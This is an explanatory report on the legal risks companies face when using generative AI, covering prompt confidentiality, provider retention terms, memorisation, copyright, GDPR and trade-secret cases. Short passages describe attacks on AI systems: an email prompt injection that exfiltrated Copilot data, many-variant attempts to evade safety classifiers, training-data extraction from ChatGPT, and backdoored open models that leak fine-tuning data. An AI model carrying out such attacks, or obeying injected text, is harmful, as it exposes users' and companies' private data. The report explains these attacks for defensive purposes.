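# Legal Risks of Generative AI in Companies: Confidential Inputs, Copyright in Outputs, and AI-Written Code

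## What laws apply when a company uses generative AI?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Companies use it to draft letters, summarise contracts, answer customers and write programs. Most buy access from another firm instead of building their own, send that firm their material over the internet, and put the results into their own documents and products. This carries legal risk because the material they send may be confidential, the results may copy somebody else's work, and the company may not own the results.

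No single US statute covers these risks, which instead fall under older laws on copyright, trade secrets, licences and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes courts applying the existing Copyright Act to AI while bills about training data are pending. The White House has supported leaving the copyright question about training to the courts. By one count in the briefing, copyright owners have filed more than 150 US lawsuits against AI companies. A business that only uses AI must therefore often infer its own legal position from rulings about AI companies' conduct.

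By Goldman Sachs's reading of the latest Census Bureau survey, 25.0% of US establishments use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The share using generative AI is probably lower, because the survey question covers any kind of AI, including voice recognition, in any business function (reprinted in Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

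### Training, answering and memorisation

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) explains to lawyers how the weights are produced and what they do. The provider (the company that runs the model and sells access to it) assembles a huge body of text. Training software then has the model predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it, and adjusts the weights slightly wherever the prediction is poor. When the provider stops training, the weights stay fixed until someone trains the model further.

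A prompt is everything the user sends, including uploaded files. To answer it, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The dog barked at the", it may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair". The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the output is complete. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. A company that wants to know later where a piece of code came from should keep the output as well as the prompt.

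A model's weights do not change when it answers a prompt, so a document that an employee pastes into a chat window does not become part of the model at that point. This can happen later if the provider stores the prompt and uses it for training. The provider's terms determine whether it may store and train on prompts, and who can read the stored ones.

Memorisation complicates the legal position. Lemley and Cooper use the word to mean that a model's weights store part of its training data so closely that the model can reproduce it. Nobody can find where a given book is stored in a model, but researchers can describe the probabilities the model gives to different continuations of a text. Most text has many plausible continuations, while in a memorised passage one is far more likely than the rest. Researchers detect memorisation through extraction, which means getting the model to produce the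 passage. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, has reproduced the whole of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word. Models can also memorise software code. Memorisation is very uneven, and Lemley and Cooper warn against generalising even about a single model, since it may have memorised one work and not another.

A match between an output and an existing work does not by itself prove memorisation. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives two other explanations: the words may be so ordinary that any good model would produce them, or they may already have been in the prompt. Researchers therefore usually require a matching run of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, before they treat it as extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) sets a stricter test, counting a passage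 as extracted only if the model is more likely to produce it than comparable text that was absent from its training data. This caution is important for code, because convention leads programmers to write much the same few lines for the same small task.

Courts disagree about whether a model that has memorised a work legally contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper recount that a Munich court found in 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion held no copy of the photographs at issue. US courts have not yet faced the question. The answer could also affect companies that only use these models, because if the weights are a copy, a company that downloads an open model to its own server makes another one, even if nobody ever prompts the model for the work.

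### The parties

The main party is the deploying company, whose staff or products use the model. It has contracts with the provider, its employees and its customers. It has no contract with the novelists, photographers and programmers whose work the provider used to train the model, and these owners often do not know the company exists.

Copyright matters so much here because it binds everyone, whereas a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. A programmer can therefore bring a copyright claim against a business she has never dealt with.

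### Copyright, trade secrets, licences and contracts

Copyright gives the author of an original work the right to stop others from copying, distributing or adapting it. In the United States, this right arises automatically once the author has written the work down or otherwise recorded it, but the owner must register the work before suing. Copyright covers computer programs as well as books. The Ninth Circuit's *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, distinguishes the "how" of a work, meaning its protected expression, from the "what", meaning its unprotected ideas. Copyright also does not protect facts, procedures, systems or methods of operation. A rival may write its own program that calculates prices by the same method, but it may not copy the code.

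*17.5 Copyright Infringement—Elements*, a companion instruction from the same court, requires a copyright owner to prove that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original expression from the work. Neither instruction lists intent as an element. Reese, in *Innocent Infringement in U.S. Copyright Law*, dates the clear rule to a 1931 Supreme Court decision. Since then, people who copy in good faith have been as liable as those who copy knowingly, and innocence can only reduce some of the penalties.

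Infringement does require copying, however, so two people who independently write the same thing have not infringed each other's rights. Since direct evidence of copying is rare, owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar, meaning alike in their protected expression. A defendant can reply that they never saw the work, but AI weakens that defense. According to the Congressional Research Service, evidence that a model was trained on a work might be enough to show access. If courts accept that reasoning, never having seen the original will not help an employee much.

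Employers can also be liable for what their staff do. Under the Ninth Circuit's wording, a company is liable for an infringement, even one it did not know about, if it profited directly and had the right and ability to control the infringement. Thompson Coburn's *Supreme Court Confirms Indirect Copyright Liability Standard* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had infringed music copyrights. According to the court's summary, reproduced by FindLaw, a company that merely supplies a service is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored the service to it. The ruling may make it harder to hold an AI provider responsible for what its customers do with the tool, but it does not protect a company that ships the copied material itself.

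A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Trade secret law can protect much that copyright does not, such as a formula, a method or a list of customers. The protection lasts only as long as the secrecy does, and the owner must be able to prove that it took those measures. The law firm KJK argues in *The Hidden Legal Risks of AI Transformation* (2026) that even an approved AI tool can weaken a company's claim if it spreads the information to people and systems outside the controls that protected it. Companies also hold other people's secrets under confidentiality agreements, and mishandling these secrets breaches the agreement even if they never get out.

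A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. Some licences are private and paid for, while an open-source licence lets anyone use and change the code on stated conditions. Permissive open-source licences mainly require users to keep the author's notice. Copyleft licences also require anyone who distributes a work based on the code to offer it under the same licence, with its source code. A licence can grant only the rights that its grantor holds, so when an AI provider grants a customer all rights in an output, the grant does not include the rights of a programmer whose code the output happens to repeat.

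Contracts govern much of the rest. AI providers offer consumer terms, usually to individuals, and business terms to companies, and the two differ on training, storage and confidentiality. A company that sells software commonly promises its customers that the product infringes nobody's rights. It may add an indemnity, which is a promise to pay the customer's legal costs and damages if the product does infringe. According to KJK, AI providers indemnify their own customers on much narrower terms than those customers promise to others, so the company deploying the AI has to cover the difference.

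### The insurer's pricing module

An engineer at a hypothetical insurer has to replace an old pricing module, 400 lines of code that calculate a driver's premium. The company keeps the module confidential because a rival could learn from its discounts where to undercut the insurer. The engineer pastes the whole module into a coding assistant and asks for a modern version that handles more kinds of policy. She tests the code it returns, edits parts of it, asks for more, and ends up with a module of 2,000 lines. The insurer ships the new module in the quoting software it licenses to independent brokers.

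This situation is not unusual. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May, compared with 19.8% of businesses nationally. KJK cites a Verizon analysis in which source code was the type of data people most often sent to unauthorised AI tools. In the same analysis, 67% of those who used AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts. If the engineer did too, the terms she clicked through when she signed up would govern the pasted module, and the insurer may never have read them.

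Pasting the 400 lines gives the provider a copy, at least for a moment and perhaps for much longer. Its staff may be able to read the code, the provider may be free to train on it, and a court may be able to order its disclosure. Any of these could affect whether the insurer can still claim the module as a trade secret.

One legal question is whose work the reply copies. Some of the 2,000 lines will probably repeat the insurer's own module, which was in the prompt. Those lines are not evidence of memorisation, and the insurer needs no permission to use them. Other lines may match a public software library for much longer than chance or convention would explain. If the model memorised that library, the insurer has distributed another author's expression to its brokers, perhaps in breach of an open-source licence that the assistant never displayed. The engineer's good faith would not be a defence.

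The insurer may not own all of the finished module. It presumably owns the original 400 lines, which its employees wrote. But US copyright protects only what a human author created, so the lines the assistant wrote may belong to nobody, and a broker who copied them might not infringe the insurer's copyright. The engineer's own edits and arrangement are more likely to be protected.

An unfavourable answer to one of these questions does not secure a favourable answer to another. As KJK points out, a company can own nothing in an output and still be fully liable for what the output copied. One problem can also make another worse. Where copyright is thin, a software company relies on secrecy, which the insurer may already have weakened by pasting the module. If a copyleft licence also applies to the new code, the insurer could have to choose between offering its brokers the source code, including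 its discounts, and withdrawing the module.

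## Where does a prompt go, and who can see it?

When the insurer's engineer sends a question, her coding assistant's software resends the earlier exchanges with it, because the model usually keeps no record of a conversation between requests. The software may also attach other project files that she didn't choose to send. Over an afternoon, the provider can receive the 400 lines of pricing code dozens of times.

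A prompt travels over an encrypted connection, so no one can read it on the way. The provider then decrypts it, because the model can compute only on readable text. OpenAI also encrypts the conversations it stores for business customers. That helps against a thief who copies the disks, but not against the provider, which ordinarily holds the keys.

Which firm receives a prompt depends on how the customer gets access to the model. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic handles the data when a customer calls its API, the interface through which other software uses a model. If the customer buys the same model through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon handles the data. If a third firm sells the assistant, that firm handles the data too, and each firm may have subcontractors, such as hosting companies. Connected tools add more recipients. Anthropic's zero-retention arrangement does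 not cover outside tools, and a website the model fetches may log the request.

Automated classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise misuse such as fraud and hacking, check the traffic. A flag changes how long the provider keeps the text. Anthropic stores flagged prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives these periods for personal accounts, and its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for companies. A flag does not prove misconduct, since an insurer's fraud team might set one off by pasting in phishing emails to study them.

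A flag can also lead to people reading a conversation. For Anthropic's most capable models, its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises that no employee can read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for example after a flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Free services can allow much broader human review. Under an April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, human reviewers may read what people submit to the unpaid service.

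The engineer's own employer can often read her prompts too. Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can access, share and remove staff content. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require companies to tell their staff that the employer controls the data in company accounts.

### Consumer terms and business terms

Consumer terms give the provider the most freedom. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, OpenAI may use individuals' content to develop and improve its services, though users can switch training off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a choice for people on personal plans to let the company train on their new chats and coding sessions and keep them for up to five years.

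Anthropic removes identifying details from those five-year copies, but removing the engineer's name from the pricing module would leave the insurer's discounts in it. If she deletes the chat, Anthropic will not use it to train future models, but cannot remove it from models already trained on it or from training runs in progress.

The same product can fall under either kind of contract. Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, comes under the consumer terms when a programmer signs in with a personal subscription, and under the business terms when she uses her company's account. Similarly, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, announced in March 2026 that from 24 April it would train on prompts, outputs and code snippets from its individual Copilot plans unless users opted out. The change did not apply to its Business and Enterprise plans.

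Under the 2025 terms for the Gemini API, Google uses what people submit to the unpaid service to improve its products, but does not use prompts from the paid service this way. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, Google applies the paid-service data rules to free use as well. An American developer testing an idea on the free tier therefore has less protection than a German one doing the same thing.

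Business terms generally rule out training on customer content unless the customer agrees to it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid such training, but a customer can lift the ban by switching on Development Partner Mode, so a company should know which of its administrators can change that setting. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* ruled out using customer content to improve the services, without exception. The newer clause, as ConductAtlas quotes it, adds "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use" and lists preventing abuse among the permitted uses.

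Business terms also promise confidentiality. Under Anthropic's, prompts and outputs count as the customer's confidential information. Anthropic may share them only with employees, agents and advisers who need them and are bound to secrecy, and it must protect them with at least reasonable care. The promise does not prevent disclosure under a legal order, which a later section covers. Consumer terms generally contain no equivalent. A privacy policy limits what the provider does with personal data, so it does not protect something like a pricing formula.

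Clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer removes part of this protection, because Anthropic then keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years, on business plans as well as personal ones.

The table compares the defaults. Dates show when each position applied, since providers change these pages often.

| Provider | Training on personal accounts | Training on business accounts | Default storage for business accounts |
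|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out (2025) | Only if the customer agrees (January 2026) | API: 30 days. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise: until someone deletes the chat |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it (July 2026) | Only if the customer opts in (November 2026) | API: none for most models, 30 days for the most capable (December 2026). Team and Enterprise chats: until someone deletes them |
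| Google | Yes, unless the user turns off activity storage (2025) | Not without the customer's permission (2025) | Paid Gemini API: 55 days, to detect abuse (2025) |
| Microsoft and GitHub | Yes, unless the user opts out (GitHub since April 2026) | No (2025) | Microsoft 365 Copilot: the customer's own settings. GitHub Copilot Business: none in the code editor, 28 days elsewhere (2025) |

The 30-day figure for OpenAI's API comes from its privacy page, as quoted by ConductAtlas. Business subscriptions to chat products usually mean long storage, because people want to return to old conversations, though companies often assume the opposite. ChatGPT Enterprise customers can set a storage period of at least 90 days for the whole workspace. Anthropic stores the transcripts of some coding sessions on staff computers for six years by default, so that the employer can audit them.

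### Zero data retention

A company that wants none of its prompts stored can ask for zero data retention, but the arrangement has many exceptions. Under the original form of Anthropic's arrangement, Anthropic does not store prompts or outputs once it has returned the answer. This covers the API and Claude Code when it runs on a company's API keys, but not the ordinary chat windows of the Team and Enterprise plans or Claude for Excel. Claude Code on the Enterprise plan has a separate arrangement. Each organisation within a customer's account also needs its own activation, so a newly created division may lack the protection its parent has.

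Some functions need storage to work. Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire, and it may keep data from its code-execution tool for up to 30 days. It warns customers not to rely on the API to block these functions. An engineer at a company with zero retention can upload the pricing module as a file and get a normal answer, with no warning that Anthropic has kept a copy.

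Other exceptions apply regardless of which functions a customer uses. Anthropic may still store content that its classifiers flag or that the law requires it to keep, and it retains the classifiers' results even where it retains no text. OpenAI's exception is narrower. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that the company keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

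On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began storing all prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, and a classifier that checks each request separately can miss the pattern.

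Customers with strict secrecy duties then had to choose between the best models and zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was responding by testing a system in which software looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a similar design, along with zero retention for eligible customers on two of the restricted models until the design was ready.

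Anthropic's version entered public beta in November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system in which the customer stores the prompts and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans them there and reports suspicious activity to the customer's security team, but Anthropic's staff cannot read the text. The customer now holds the record instead of the provider, and has to secure it, pay for it and perhaps produce it in a lawsuit.

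As of December 2026, zero retention is still hardest to get for the most capable models, which an engineer rewriting a difficult module has good reason to want. Her company can turn on 30-day storage in one workspace and keep zero retention in the rest, which limits the exposure to the projects that need those models.

### Personal accounts and the Samsung episode

The most common way for a secret to leave a company is for an employee to paste it into an account the company does not control. Most users in the Verizon analysis reached AI tools through such accounts. The employer then has no contract with the provider covering the pasted text, cannot delete it, and may not know it was shared.

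Samsung is the usual example, but retellings often go further than the evidence. The magazine *Economist Korea* reported on 30 March 2023 that Samsung's semiconductor division had let staff use ChatGPT from 11 March and recorded three incidents within about 20 days. In the first, an employee pasted in faulty source code from a program connected with a measurement database and asked for a fix. In the second, an employee submitted code for identifying defective equipment and asked for improvements. In the third, an employee transcribed a recording of a meeting and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes. Samsung responded by limiting the size of prompts.

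On 2 May 2023, Bloomberg reported on an internal memo in which Samsung told staff it had found that an engineer had uploaded sensitive code. The company banned generative AI tools on its own devices and networks because it feared that data on outside servers would be hard to retrieve and delete, and could be shown to other users.

Together the two reports are good evidence that Samsung employees sent confidential material to OpenAI. Neither contains evidence that OpenAI trained a model on it, that ChatGPT repeated any of it to somebody else, or that a competitor obtained it. Training was possible, because OpenAI then trained on consumer conversations unless users opted out. "Samsung's secrets leaked through ChatGPT" is accurate if "leaked" means that the material left Samsung's control, but the reporting does not support the claim that a model revealed the secrets to the public.

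### Shared links, breaches and connected tools

Users can also publish their own conversations, sometimes without realizing it, because a shared link turns a chat into a web page. On personal plans, anyone with the link can usually read the page. In the business version, such links let teammates open particular conversations, according to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

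In July 2025 *Fast Company* found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had ticked an option that made them discoverable, and OpenAI removed the option within days. The next month *Forbes* reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok's share button had put them on the open web without a comparable warning. Neither exposure involved hacking or memorisation. A company can check for the same problem by searching for its own project names.

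Breaches at providers have so far exposed less than people fear, though the record is short. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have revealed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese provider DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held over a million lines of logs, including chat histories. In November 2025 an attacker took data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used. The data included API customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts.

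The Mixpanel case shows why it is worth asking about subcontractors, and the DeepSeek case shows why it is also worth asking how long prompts are stored, since an intruder cannot take prompts that were not kept.

Connected tools create a newer risk that is harder to control by contract. A company may let an assistant read its email, shared drives and calendar to answer questions about them. The model receives the user's request and the fetched documents as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions it should follow. This makes it vulnerable to an attack called prompt injection. For example, an outsider can send an email containing instructions for the assistant, which may act on them.

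In June 2025 the firm Aim Security disclosed that a single incoming email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out information from the recipient's files, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. The programmer Simon Willison describes the dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, while better wording in the assistant's instructions only makes it less likely. A provider's promise not to train on prompts doesn't prevent this kind of theft, because the data leaves through the customer's own tools.

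### Can a model repeat what it was trained on?

Samsung said in its memo that it feared a model would learn one customer's secret and repeat it to another. For that to happen, the provider must train on the prompt, the model must memorise it, and someone must get the model to reproduce it. Researchers have tested the last two steps on other material.

Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, attacked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They had it generate 600,000 passages and used statistical measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised. They checked these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, against the training data, and confirmed that 604 were memorised. Some contained names or contact details of private individuals. Some came from a single training document, so text does not have to be repeated across the web to be memorised,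 although later work found that repetition makes memorisation much more likely.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023) moved on to a commercial product, ChatGPT. They found that asking it to repeat one word forever sometimes made it output training text instead. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, which they verified against a very large collection of web text. Of the outputs they tested, 16.9% contained memorised personal information, such as email addresses and phone numbers. OpenAI then blocked that particular request.

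Both studies tested models that have long since been replaced, and neither recovered anybody's prompts. The recovered text came from web pages in the providers' training data. The studies do show that a model can memorise a passage that appeared only rarely in its training data, and that safety training can hide this from ordinary users. A model is much less likely to memorise a single pasted module than a page copied across a thousand websites, but the risk is not zero if the provider trains on the module.

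Recent work points to a different danger when companies train models themselves. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller set of examples, often a company's own support tickets or code. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025), by Zhang, Sun, Yang and colleagues, describes an attack in which a dishonest publisher plants a hidden behaviour in a free model before releasing it. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a service, and the publisher then extracts that data by sending the model ordinary queries. The researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private training questions in realistic settings, and 94.9% under more favourable conditions.

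That attack requires a malicious publisher who can also access the finished service, so the percentages do not describe the risk of an ordinary fine-tuned model. They do show how much private text such a model can hold. A company that fine-tunes a model on its pricing department's data should treat the model as confidential to the same degree as the data, and decide who may query it accordingly.

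It is much harder to tell whether a model was trained on one particular document. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained many models of up to a billion parameters on known data, then tried to guess which documents each had been trained on. Their best attacks did better than chance but scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is reassuring to a company that fears exposure. But a company that suspects a provider of breaking its promise will rarely be able to prove it by testing the model from outside, and would need the provider's records.

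### When prompts hold personal data

A prompt often contains information about people, such as a customer's complaint, a job application or a driver's accident history. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) then applies, and the UK has kept nearly the same rules. The GDPR assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An insurer that uses an AI assistant to summarise claims is normally the controller, and the assistant's provider, under business terms, is normally its processor.

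Article 28 requires a written contract between the controller and the processor. The contract must bind the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, engage subcontractors only with permission, help the controller answer people's requests about their data, submit to audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. Anthropic's commercial terms automatically include this contract as an addendum. Under OpenAI's older terms, customers had to fill in a form to get one, so a company that signed up under those terms should check that it submitted the form.

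A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes, such as training, becomes a controller for that use, and the company then needs a legal ground for handing over its customers' data. The provider's role is less clear in safety monitoring. Anthropic states that it acts as the customer's processor when it reviews traffic to its most capable models through a cloud platform. Monitoring arguably protects the customer, since it may reveal that the customer's credentials were stolen. But Anthropic imposes the monitoring and decides what to look for, which is closer to what a controller does. A company with sensitive data should record its own reasoning about which role applies.

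When an employee uses a personal account, the company has no Article 28 contract with the provider. The Dutch data protection authority warned in August 2024 that it had received several reports of data breaches caused by staff entering personal data into chatbots. An employee of a medical practice had entered patients' data against the practice's rules, and a telecom worker had entered a file of customers' addresses. The authority regarded the entry itself as the breach, whether or not anyone misused the data. A controller must ordinarily report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

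Most large providers are American, so the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad usually matter as well. European customers of Anthropic contract with its Irish company, but the rules still apply if their data goes to the United States. Data may go to US companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which the EU's General Court upheld in September 2025. The challenger, the French politician Philippe Latombe, has appealed. Other transfers usually rely on standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission, together with an assessment of the foreign country's law.

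Regulators have acted most firmly on transfers to China. South Korea's privacy commission found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a Chinese cloud company without consent. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as unlawful, because the company had not shown that German users' data would have adequate protection in China. Italy's data protection authority had already blocked the service in January.

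Italy also brought the best-known case against OpenAI. Its data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT from processing Italian users' data at the end of March 2023 and lifted the order four weeks later, after OpenAI made changes. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had failed to report the March 2023 breach to it, and had no proper age checks. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

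Companies should therefore be wary of advice that still presents the fine as settled law. Even before the ruling, the fine had limited relevance to them, because the Garante was judging OpenAI as the controller of its own consumer service. OpenAI has since established itself in Ireland, and the Garante passed its file to the Irish Data Protection Commission, which is now the company's lead data protection regulator for the whole EU.

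## Does giving a trade secret to an AI tool end its protection?

A trade secret can lose its legal protection if its owner handles it carelessly, whereas data protection law still covers a driver's accident history after a company has mishandled it. If the insurer has been careless enough with its pricing module, a court may find that it has no trade secret left to protect, even against a rival who took the code dishonestly.

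### The test in the statutes

The main US statute is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners of trade secrets sue in federal court. Its test, set out in the United States Code's *Definitions* (2021), has two parts. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Until 2016 the second part referred to what "the public" knew. Under the present wording, the insurer's discounts must be unknown to other insurers, not just to ordinary drivers.

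An owner who sues must also prove misappropriation, meaning that someone acquired, disclosed or used the secret wrongfully, for example through theft or breach of a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent work are not wrongful, so an actuary at a rival who infers the discounts from advertised prices has done nothing unlawful.

The EU's test, set out in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the Trade Secrets Directive, is similar. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The directive does not specify those steps, as the law firm Winston & Strawn's *EU Trade Secrets Directive* notes.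 The UK adopted the same definition in 2018.

The United States has more case law on what is reasonable. Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, lists evidence that courts have considered, including confidentiality agreements, digital security, staff training, document labels and limits on access. A company does not need a fixed set of these measures, because the standard varies with the secret and its setting.

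Neither statute has a specific rule for an owner who gives a secret to an outsider. American courts take that rule from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data on its pesticides, and objected to a law that let the agency disclose the data and rely on them when rivals applied to sell similar products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, but added that an owner loses that property by disclosing the secret to people "under no obligation to protect the confidentiality of the information."

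Lawyers quote that sentence more often than the rest of the judgment, but the rest bears more directly on AI contracts. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide statute let companies mark data as trade secrets and guaranteed that the EPA would not disclose that data or use it for a rival's application. The court held that breaking this guarantee could amount to taking Monsanto's property, for which the government would owe compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted earlier, because nobody had promised confidentiality, and a general criminal law against officials leaking secrets did not amount to a promise. It had no claim for data it submitted later either, because the amended statute already set out what the agency might do with it.

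Monsanto was suing a government, so the comparison with a software contract is loose. Still, users whose consumer terms disclose training on their chats know beforehand what the recipient may do with the information, as companies did under the later statute. Business terms with a confidentiality clause are closer to the confidentiality guarantee in force from 1972 to 1978.

### *Trinidad v. OpenAI*

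The first US decision to apply this rule to a chatbot came in a lawsuit that Rebecca Trinidad, representing herself, filed against OpenAI in July 2025. She said that she had developed "protocols and frameworks" for AI agents in conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had copied them into its own products, including its research agent and a study feature. In January 2026, Judge Jon Tigar of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all her claims and did not allow her to try again (*Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*).

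Judge Tigar found that Trinidad had not described any measure she took to keep the frameworks secret. She had admitted developing them with ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. Applying *Monsanto*, he concluded that she had disclosed them to a company with no duty to protect them and so had no trade secret.

Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output. Tigar replied that ownership was irrelevant, because a person can own information that is not secret. Trinidad also argued that the terms were an unfair contract she had no chance to negotiate, so her consent did not count. Tigar held that she had agreed to the disclosure by accepting the terms, and that this ended the secrecy whether or not her consent was enforceable as a contract.

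That second holding could hurt companies. An employer whose engineer clicked through a provider's consumer terms would want to argue that she had no authority to accept them on its behalf. But on Tigar's reasoning, a flaw in the contract does not restore secrecy. One important difference is that Trinidad chose to disclose information that she said was her own, while an engineer on a personal account discloses her employer's.

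*Trinidad* is weak authority on whether a company loses protection by using a business account. The judge decided the case on the ground that the provider owed no duty of secrecy, and so had no reason to consider the effect of a confidentiality clause. Under business terms, the provider usually does owe that duty. Trinidad also pleaded no protective measures, whereas almost any company could point to passwords and employment contracts. She said she had published some of the work online, which might have defeated her claim even if she had never used ChatGPT.

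The decision also carries less weight because no lawyer argued that a provider's servers are a poor analogy for public disclosure. Tigar called the plaintiff's story "highly improbable" and noted that courts had dismissed her similar suits against other AI companies as frivolous. Other judges do not have to follow a trial court's decision, and this one contains little argument for them to consider. It is better authority on consumer accounts, but even there the reasoning does not cover a user who has switched training off.

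### *West Technology Group v. Sundstrom*

*Trinidad* was a claim against a provider. Companies are more likely to sue an employee or a competitor. In February 2024, two related technology businesses from Nebraska sued Karl Sundstrom, a former salesman, in Connecticut. National Law Review's *Mind Your Audience* (2024) summarises their complaint. They alleged that he had recorded confidential calls without the consent of everyone on them, using Otter, an AI service that joins and transcribes online meetings. They said they found out four days after firing him, when Otter tried to join a sales call under his name. The transcripts were in his Otter account, so he could still read them.

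The companies sued Sundstrom for misappropriation and for breach of the confidentiality clauses in his employment agreements. Besides the claims involving AI, they accused him of forwarding more than 200 confidential messages to his personal email, according to Law360's *West Technology Group, LLC et al v. Sundstrom* (2024). The judge ordered him to return any documents he still had and to swear that he had kept nothing. The parties settled in November 2024 and jointly asked for a permanent injunction.

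Since the case settled, it does not establish whether an AI transcript ends secrecy. Law firms sometimes cite it beside *Trinidad* as a second warning about AI tools, but the companies could win on trade secrets only if the content of the calls was still secret after Otter had recorded it. An employer that argues too forcefully that an unapproved tool exposed its information may therefore defeat its own trade secret claim.

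### A strict rule or a contextual one

Some lawyers read the early cases strictly. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* concludes that sharing confidential information with a public AI tool, without safeguards, is legally the same as disclosing it to the world. It bases this on *Trinidad* and *United States v. Heppner*, a February 2026 ruling that a criminal defendant's chats with the chatbot Claude were not privileged. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that employees who paste in source code or customer lists may be "quietly dismantling" trade secret protection.

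A strict rule has some merit. The provider's staff and systems can read the text, the terms may allow training on it, and the user had notice of both. A court can apply the rule without investigating what happened inside the provider.

But giving a secret to a provider does not make it public. If the pricing module sits in a log on the provider's servers, no other insurer knows the discounts, so the information is as valuable as before. *Protecting Trade Secrets When Employees Use AI*, from the law firm Klemchuk, notes that companies routinely disclose secrets to vendors, licensees and advisers on terms meant to preserve confidentiality. A rule that ignored those terms would also threaten protection for a secret formula kept with a cloud storage company.

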